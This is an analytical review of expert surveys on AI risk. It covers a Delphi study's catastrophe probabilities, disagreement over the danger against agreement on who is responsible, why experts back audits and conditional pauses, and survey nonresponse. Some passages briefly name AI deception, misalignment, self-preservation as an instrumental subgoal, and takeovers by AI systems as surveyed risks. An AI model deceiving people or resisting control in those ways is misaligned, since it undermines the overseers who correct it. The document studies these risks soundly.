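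The shortage of industry panellists is a particular problem for a method that depends on hearing both sides. The panel ranked the need to keep regulation from stifling innovation last of seven emerging issues, and only three of 22 panellists named overly strict regulation as a major gap in the EU's approach. Yet Ojanen and colleagues describe how, since 2025, concern about competitiveness has pushed the EU towards simplifying and loosening its digital rules. The panel included few people likely to argue for that change, so the study provides little evidence about an argument that soon shaped EU policy.

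## The Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited a panel more than nine times the size of the European one and took it through rounds of feedback and revision, which the European study left out. They asked the experts how severe the risks from AI are, who is most vulnerable to them and who is responsible for addressing them, rather than which practices or policies they favoured. Because one panel answered all these questions, readers can compare its agreement about who should act with its disagreement about the danger.

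### How the survey worked

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. They judged 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,700 documented risks into categories such as fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so they did not have to guess about unfamiliar fields as respondents to the 2024 survey did. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. But because different people rated different risks, a risk may score highly partly because its specialists are unusually worried about it.

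To rate severity, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm for the period up to late 2030. Suppose an expert puts 5 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic harm. That expert sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the mean severity is 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

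In the second and third rounds, experts found their earlier answers already filled in. This saved time, but it also made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

### The chance of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it remained above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

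| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

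The intervals overlap so much that the order of these risks means little. The interval for false information includes values below 10%, so the count of 18 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower. Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a descriptive reference level and acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

News coverage introduced several errors. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the five risks in the table as those with the highest probabilities of catastrophe, but they are the five with the highest mean severity. AI misalignment is not among them, although its probability of catastrophe, about 17%, was well above that of false information. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) stated that one in five scientists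 think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The roughly 20% figure is the average probability that such capabilities will cause a catastrophe, not the share of scientists who expect AI to develop them.

Readers also cannot add up the probabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. The categories do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers therefore warned against combining the figures. Co-author Michael Noetel nevertheless gave a single figure, a chance of "at least" 10%, in University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk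 of AI catastrophes* (2026). That is defensible as a minimum, because the chance of any catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one.

The finding that all 24 risks stayed above 5% is weaker than it sounds because the severity scale had no category for one of them, harm to AI systems that might be sentient. Experts found the scale hard to apply to this risk. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and caution that its low ratings do not mean experts thought it unimportant.

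### What counts as catastrophic

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas of harm. Examples include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, the global collapse of democracy and a global loss of privacy. The results are therefore not estimates of the chance of human extinction or even mass death, since an expert could put 20 points on catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. Axios gave this definition, but its article opened by describing a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or harm that "could kill millions".

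The financial threshold is easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, their lost wages would reach $100 billion, even if AI made society as a whole better off.

The scale also did not specify whether the loss had to come from one event or could build up over five years. A panellist who commented on fraud took $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, which adds up to $100 billion over the period, and believed that AI-enabled scams had already passed it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years of ordinary crime at that rate would exceed the threshold in one country, although AI is responsible for only part of those losses. An expert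 who had a single disaster in mind would have given a much lower probability than this panellist, even if both expected the same things to happen.

Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for catastrophic losses at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after six experts tested the questionnaire, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. Severe losses still ended at $10 billion, which left a gap between the two categories, and at least one panellist asked where to put a loss that fell in it.

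A scale that covers everything from deaths to loss of privacy also has to rate very different harms as equal. The team acknowledges that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and suggests a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

### The mitigation scenario

The experts expected every risk to be less severe with pragmatic mitigations. Their estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for only four other risks: 12% for environmental harm and for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment.

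Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario description vague. They feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP to spend on mitigation, would anchor experts to a number whose practical meaning even specialists did not know. In the pilot test, experts took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic, near-term measures.

In the main study, however, their comments describe very different measures. One expert on dangerous capabilities imagined controls on computing power, capability thresholds and compulsory evaluations before deployment. An expert on the loss of human autonomy pictured labels showing where content came from, takedowns of harmful material and screens offering users a choice of service. Another panellist objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry does not cut costs on safety. The team accepts that these differences add noise to the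 comparison between scenarios.

The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most, in percentage points, for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that mitigations may already be under way, or that the higher figures may have had further to fall. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations, but comparing proportional reductions partly adjusts for the higher starting figures. The estimated chance fell by about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralisation, but by 58% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

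One panellist's comment suggests why racing might be comparatively easy to reduce. Developers all stand to lose if an accident provokes a public backlash, so they could form a jointly owned insurance company that sets minimum standards and polices its members. Saeri and colleagues are less hopeful that developers will act by themselves, because any company that slows down is put at a disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. Both views can be right, since the scenario asked experts to assume that somebody makes the effort.

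Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which mitigations work, which ones developers or governments should adopt, or what they would cost, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% is not evidence for audits, evaluations or any other single practice. They propose another Delphi study on how effective mitigations are.

They nonetheless argue that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that reducing it requires binding measures such as regulation, liability or compulsory insurance. Their main examples are American dam safety guidelines. The comparison is loose, since engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, whereas the AI figures are averages of opinions about events that mostly have no precedent.

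The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes these conclusions to the panel, saying "Experts point to three implications", including rules with enforcement. However, the researchers themselves drew these implications from the ratings. Many panellists favoured regulation in their comments, but the questionnaire did not ask them to choose between policies.

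### Agreement on who is responsible

Experts rated how responsible each of seven groups is for each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI, a somewhat wider group than frontier developers, had a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and for most of them the ratings met the study's strict consensus criterion. The group combining governments, regulators and standards bodies also had medians of 4 or 5 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues describe its ratings as consistently high but do not explicitly claim consensus on most risks.

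The experts' median ratings for the public and AI users were generally 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in dangerous industries. Passengers suffer most when a plane crashes, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues think AI still lacks much of the law and liability that makes this arrangement work.

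Several features of the survey made agreement on responsibility easier. Rating one group highly did not require rating another lower, so an expert could make both developers and governments "primarily" responsible without deciding what either should do first. The definition of responsibility also combined who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. An expert who thought developers merely had the skills and one who blamed them for the harm could both give them a high rating. Only nine panellists worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments, so most were assigning responsibility to other people.

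The consensus rule favours extreme ratings. It requires most experts to give exactly the median rating, and a median of 5, the highest rating, means that at least half of them chose 5, while a median of 3 can occur with far fewer choosing 3. This helps to explain why, in the vulnerability ratings, 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The exact threshold is also unclear. The paper's methods section sets it at more than 60% of ratings and a supplementary file at more than 50%, while the chart captions omit it.

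A minority of panellists rejected the majority's view. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than manufacturers, who could make the product safe only by making it useless. Another thought that holding regulators responsible for AI risks was a category error, like holding judges responsible for the crimes they try. That expert wanted regulators to hold others responsible, and the panellists who gave regulators a 5 may have meant something similar.

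### Disagreement about the danger

Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. The published intervals allow only a rough estimate of the disagreement, because they describe the uncertainty of the average. That uncertainty shrinks as the number of raters grows, so individual estimates must spread much more widely than the intervals. If all 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, the interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

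A spread larger than the average suggests that many experts gave estimates well below 21.5% and a minority gave estimates far above it, because probabilities can't be negative. In an extreme case, eight out of ten experts could put the chance at 5% and two at 85%, which would give a mean of 21% even though none of them thought the chance was about one in five.

The contrast with responsibility is real, but the way the questions were asked makes it look larger than it is. Two experts who give probabilities of 5% and 40% clearly disagree, but on a five-point severity scale they might choose neighbouring levels and be counted as agreeing. The panel's typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", and the sharp disagreement was about the most extreme outcomes.

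The panel was also divided over what to worry about most. Experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most, whether or not they had rated them before. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. (These percentages fit 213 respondents and not the full 272, so they probably cover only those who stayed to the end.)

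Low percentages were likely with so many options. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so weapons and cyberattacks received more than twice that share. Overlapping categories also split the vote, since an expert worried about online falsehoods could choose from at least three categories. The results show that experts have different priorities, but an expert who left a risk out of the top three may still consider it very dangerous.

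The experts' choices of top concerns only partly matched the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked well-known risks from outside their own fields, or cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture.

### Empirical and normative disagreement

Saeri and colleagues distinguish between disagreements that better evidence could settle and those that depend on values. They consider disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because who is exposed to a risk is a question of fact, and disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for harm caused by AI agents interacting on its servers depends on how much weight one gives to indirect causes.

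They do not put severity firmly in either group. They attribute the widest disagreements, on subjects such as misalignment and power centralisation, to a lack of past cases from which to estimate a probability. Such cases do exist for cybercrime. The likelihood of a catastrophe is still a factual question, but the most decisive evidence would be a catastrophe actually happening.

In practice, facts and values are harder to separate than this. The definition of responsibility included skills and causal influence, which are partly matters of fact. Rating severity involved values, because it requires deciding how many deaths are as bad as the collapse of democracy. Some disputes seem to have been about definitions. One panellist denied that users are vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that the attacks hit developers and deployers even if users suffer the consequences. That expert and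 the majority may have expected the same harm but defined "vulnerable" differently.

### Calibration and criticism

Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, so events given a 20% chance won't necessarily happen about 20% of the time. Their panellists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The team preferred specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

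In the panel's defence, the paper describes its estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That margin is so wide that a panel average of 20% would count as consistent with a platform figure of 2%, yet the headline finding depends on whether the probability is above or below 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more closely comparable survey in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave it 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

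Those figures cover any AI accident or attack that kills at least 50 people. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths. Part of the difference may come from experts who added up losses over several years or counted harm to democracy and privacy, which would not obviously count as events in the other survey. But the comparison suggests that the Delphi figures are high, particularly if readers take them as estimates for a single disaster.

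Published criticism of the study is sparse. Commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI might not have increased the danger, and experts might merely associate it with existing dangers because it is becoming part of everything. The post shows no reply to this comment.

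Some panellists had already raised the same problem. One asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it, and gave the example of a statistical test of kidney function. The test underestimates how ill some patients are, so they may die waiting for a transplant. But if the alternative is a blood test that their insurance does not cover, abandoning the statistical test might not save them. The instructions did not specify which kind of harm to count, and the choice could considerably change the answer for old problems such as fraud or pollution.

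The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a partial answer for much larger disasters, because it asked about catastrophes both from AI and from any cause, defined as events that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total risk to AI if the technology advances rapidly, but only about 30% if it advances slowly. Even in this survey, some experts gave AI a large share because they found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part, which is close to the association that Grilo suspected.

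## Why experts who disagree about the danger can agree on practices

The panel of Saeri and colleagues largely agreed that developers and governments are responsible for addressing AI risks, but its members gave very different estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030. Surveys about worse outcomes over longer periods show similar disagreement. Many people who disagree about the danger still want the same precautions, and comparing the benefits and drawbacks of those precautions can explain much of this agreement.

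### How widely the estimates vary

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains no more than a capable assistant, and 10% if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given system would be may therefore give very different estimates if they expect different systems.

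People who work on these risks tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, polled its attendees. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover dangers such as nuclear war. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

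The median attendee thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it sooner tended to estimate higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Earlier surveys reached many more AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four waves of its survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) covers the 2023 wave, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The middle 90%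 of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures.

The share of 2023 respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51%. Kauk asked 241 language models the question that had a median answer of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

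The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared specialists with superforecasters. A summary Hadshar wrote with the institute gives separate medians for the AI experts among the specialists. The table compares the surveys, newest first.

| Respondents | Asked in | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
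| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | AI reduces the population to under 5,000 | 2100 | 3% |
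| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |

Some of the variation comes from how disaster is defined. The tournament's AI experts thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as near-total extinction. The deadline matters even more, since the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 2.13% by 2100 but 0.01% by 2030.

Experts disagree about the danger even when they all answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100. A collapse counted if it kept the population under 1 million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptical group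 put it at 0.12%. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap does not show how much experts usually differ, but differing definitions can hardly explain it.

Discussion does not seem to close such gaps either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the 2022 tournament did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Experts might never recommend precautions if they first had to agree on the probability of disaster.

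#### Field's explanation for the disagreement

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), an informal term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The 111 respondents, mostly academics, rated statements about AI instead of giving probabilities. Field found two outlooks. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool people could control and switch off, while others saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own.

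Respondents with the "tool" outlook knew less about AI safety research, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It could also arise because worried people read more about safety. Reading a short text on the subject barely changed respondents' views, although people can learn only a little from one text.

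### Ratings and probabilities measure different things

An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both answer "strongly agree" on third-party audits. Both answers count as 2 in the mean agreement score, even though their estimates differ so much.

Experts who give very different probabilities of harm can still give a practice the same rating, because the rating is a judgement about what somebody should do. Similarly, people who disagree about the chance of a house fire may all want a smoke alarm. High agreement on practices is therefore no evidence that experts agree about the danger, but it is no less genuine when they disagree.

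The form of the question also affects how much disagreement is visible. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but one respondent could have had a 1% chance in mind and another a 90% chance. Numeric questions might also reveal disagreement about practices. If researchers asked experts how much money a developer should spend on an audit, the answers might vary by orders of magnitude.

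### When a practice is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if nobody adopts the practice, and *L* the loss that the disaster would cause. The expected loss is then *pL*. If the practice removes a share *r* of the risk, the probability falls to *p*(1 − *r*), which reduces the expected loss by *prL*. The practice is worth its cost, *C*, if the saving is larger:

*prL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*rL*)

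The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even probability. Anyone who estimates that *p* is above it should support the practice, no matter how far above.

If a disaster would cause a loss of $1 trillion, an audit that costs $10 million and removes 1% of the risk breaks even when the probability of the disaster is $10 million ÷ (0.01 × $1 trillion), or 0.1%. A pause in development that costs $100 billion and removes half the risk breaks even at a probability of $100 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion), or 20%. The table shows how much each measure would reduce the expected loss, according to three experts.

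| Expert's estimate of *p* | Saving from the audit (cost: $10 million) | Saving from the pause (cost: $100 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $5 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $250 billion |

All three experts should back the audit, but only the one who gave a probability of 50% should back the pause. A survey of these three would show unanimous support for audits and a split over pausing, even though each expert's probability stayed the same for both questions.

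These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the audit removed only 0.01% of the risk, its break-even probability would rise to 10%, and the expert whose estimate is 1% should oppose it. So for experts who disagree about the danger to support the same practice, they must still agree that it would do some good. The 2024 survey suggests that most agree about audits, since a majority thought audits would be effective against each of the four risks.

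The disasters in most of the surveys would also cost far more than $1 trillion. If AI killed 10% of the world's 8 billion people, and each death counted as a loss of only $100,000, the total would be $80 trillion. The break-even probability would fall to about 0.001% for the audit and 0.25% for the pause, so all three experts should support both.

With losses that large, a 1% estimate of *p* cannot by itself explain why someone would oppose a pause. That person must also think a pause would do more harm or less good than its supporters expect. It might, for example, delay medical advances worth trillions of dollars, or let less careful developers catch up, which could even increase the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much a planner would pay to eliminate the risk, but uses stylised scenarios because experts' guesses differ so much. They range from 0% for Yann LeCun,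 a pioneer of deep learning, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two prominent writers on AI safety.

The break-even probability also differs between society and a company. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss but the whole cost of the audit, its break-even probability would be 1% instead of 0.1%. Respondents who say what developers should do are presumably thinking of the benefit to everyone.

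### Cheap and costly measures in the surveys

A survey could test this account directly by asking the same experts how likely they think disaster is and what they think of practices with stated costs. None of the surveys on practices did this, but other results come close to such a test.

The best evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where participants also divided hypothetical resources among several global risks. AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. When they divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks, AI again came first, except in the superforecasters' answers after the tournament, where it came second to nuclear risk.

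Hadshar suggests that participants thought work on AI risk was underfunded, so extra money would do the most good there. This would explain why the superforecasters favoured AI for the $10,000 even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as one from AI. The test is incomplete, however, because the money was already set aside for reducing risk, so participants chose which risk to spend it on without having to decide whether reducing risk was worth the cost.

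Field's survey offers rough evidence that people can doubt the danger without dismissing safety work. In it, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, but only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. At least 26% therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second. The industry respondents, about 14 people, were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Respondents showed little consensus on when to build AGI, where caution could mean giving up far more.

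Researchers in the first AI Impacts survey took a similar view of safety research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if machines reached human-level ability. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks, and 12% wanted less.

#### The support for pausing

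In the 2023 survey of practices, 92% of respondents supported pausing if a developer detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Pausing could be one of the most expensive practices on the list, but this support still fits the account because the condition raises the estimated danger. An expert might put the chance of disaster from a new model at 1%, but expect only one model in 50 to have dangerous capabilities and think that all the danger comes from those. Once testers find such capabilities, the expert's estimate rises to 50%, well above the 20% at which the pause in the example breaks even. The same expert can therefore reject a general pause and strongly support a conditional one.

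This reasoning also helps explain why dangerous capability evaluations are so popular. People who disagree about the risk share a reason to support a test that could show who is right.

Experts seem less united on slowing AI development in general. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The account predicts this kind of division, but the comparison with the 98% support for audits in 2023 is loose because the two surveys asked different people at different times.

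Creating the means to slow AI development requires giving up much less than actually slowing it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for a slowdown now. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote of "the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a possibility that people with very different estimates of the risk can accept. However, a petition lists only its supporters, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate from it.

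#### A cheap practice with little support

Notifying other labs before deploying a model would cost very little money, but it had the lowest mean agreement of the 50 practices in 2023. The formula fits this result if notifications give away valuable commercial information or remove hardly any risk. But nobody has measured either quantity, and someone who can choose *C* and *r* freely can make the formula fit almost any survey result. It explains how people who disagree about the danger could agree on a practice, but it does not reliably predict which practices they will agree on.

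### Other explanations for the agreement

Experts may support some practices out of professional habit. Outside testing and incident reporting are familiar in computer security and aviation, so someone trained in those fields might recommend them for any powerful technology without estimating how likely it is to cause harm. The 2023 results only partly fit this explanation. Plans for responding to security incidents were very popular, but enterprise risk management, which is standard in large companies, had much less support and received the most "I don't know" answers. Habit can explain agreement only on practices that the respondents' own professions share.

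Habit and cost-benefit reasoning are also hard to separate, because a profession may have adopted a practice because it proved worth the cost. Researchers could distinguish them by varying the price they quote to experts. If the audit in the example cost $500 million instead of $10 million, its break-even probability would be 5%. Experts who put the probability at 1% and had weighed the costs should then withdraw their support, while those following a habit would probably keep it.

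Vague wording may also contribute. If a survey doesn't specify how costly or thorough an audit would be, each expert can imagine one that seems worthwhile given the level of risk they believe in.

Experts who worry about different risks may also support the same practice. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who think that speculation about extinction distracts from existing harms, including discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights. Such a critic could see no chance of extinction and still want audits. If a model were certain to cause $2 billion of harm through discrimination and fraud, an audit that prevented 1% of it would save $20 million, twice the audit's cost in the example.

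The 2024 survey supports this explanation. Most respondents expected audits to help against all four risks, while only a minority expected capability restrictions to reduce bias or protect democracy. Audits appeared in many more top-ten lists than capability restrictions did.

People who specialise in existential risk also worry about different things. At the February 2026 summit, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeovers by AI systems themselves, although those who expected AGI soonest leaned towards putting in more.

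Experts who support a practice for different reasons may agree less once someone has to carry it out. For example, an auditor with a fixed budget must decide how much time to spend testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons and how much to spend testing whether it discriminates. Experts who all supported audits may want that time divided quite differently.

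## Who was asked and who answered

The 98% agreement on audits in 2023 was among 51 respondents. Treating it as the view of experts in general requires assumptions about the people whose answers are missing. Some were invited but did not reply. Others were not invited, either because the researchers did not know or think of them, or because they know a great deal about AI but did not fit the researchers' idea of an expert. These gaps need separate treatment because even a complete list of safety specialists who all replied could give a poor picture of what most AI researchers think.

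### The samples compared

The table compares the main studies with a much broader survey. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people in June 2024, picked at random from researchers who had written recent AI papers on a preprint server.

| Study | Invited | Took part | Sector | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 92 | 51 (55%) | Frontier developers 49%, academia 25%, civil society 25% | Not published |
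| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 303 | 76 (25%) | Academia 41%, non-profits 39%, industry 8% | US 41%, EU 25%, UK 22% |
| Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2024 (OECD) | 379 | 166 (44%) | Academia 26%, public sector 24%, private sector 22%, civil society 21% | US 31%, UK 16%, France 14% |
| Ojanen and colleagues, 2024 | 203 | 29 (14%) | NGOs and think tanks 34%, academia 31%, EU policymakers 24%, industry 10% | Europe |
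| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 826 traceable | 163 of the 826 (20%); 272 in all | Universities 45%, other research bodies 24%, frontier developers 4% | North America 43%, Europe 36%, Asia 8% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) | Universities and research bodies 77%, industry and public sector 23% | EU 29%, US 25%, UK 11%, China 8% |

Some of these figures depend on who is counted. Of the 272 panellists in the 2025 Delphi study, 211 gave a region, and 79% of those lived in North America or Europe. If the other 61 all lived elsewhere, the share for the whole panel would be 61%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who began the questionnaire. The 4% in the table includes only the people whose answers they analysed.

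### The people who did not reply

In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents supported third-party audits, and another 41 people were invited but did not reply. Support among all 92 people invited would be 54% (50 of 92) if none of the 41 supported audits, and 99% (91 of 92) if all of them did. The true figure must lie between the two, whatever people's reasons for not replying.

The low end, where none of the 41 people who didn't respond favoured audits, is very unlikely. Schuett and colleagues chose them by the same criteria as the 51 who did respond, almost all of whom favoured audits. Even for agreement to fall below 90%, at least nine of the 41 would have to withhold support, or 22% of them, compared with 2% of the respondents. A gap that large is possible if people who disliked the idea of "AGI labs" ignored the invitation, but being too busy is a more common reason for not answering.

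Sixteen of the 50 practices would still have the support of a majority of all 92 people even in the worst case. They include dangerous capability evaluations, incident reporting, staged deployment and pausing the training of dangerous models. For less popular practices, the range of possible support is too wide to conclude much. For example, support for registering large training runs with a state body could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

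The limits also become too wide to be useful as the response rate falls. In the 2024 survey, 69 of 76 respondents thought incident reporting would reduce CBRN risks, but 227 of the people approached did not complete the questionnaire. The share of everyone approached who hold that view could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 98%. The survey of 4,260 researchers has the largest sample in the table but also the widest limits, because more than 95,000 people are missing from it. A large sample reduces chance variation but does not correct for differences between those who answer and those who don't.

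There is some evidence of such differences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the AI Impacts survey and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people and those keen to make their voices heard. The 2024 figures fit her guess about junior people. The percentages that Uuk and colleagues publish imply that about 39% of the junior experts they approached completed the questionnaire, but only 19% of the senior ones.

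Response rates differed even more between sectors. Industry experts made up 17.2% of the people approached in 2024 but 7.9% of those who answered. Roughly one in nine of them replied, compared with more than one in four academics. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the respondents as a group may therefore lack practical knowledge of what is feasible, and that academics and non-profit staff may be more cautious about AI.

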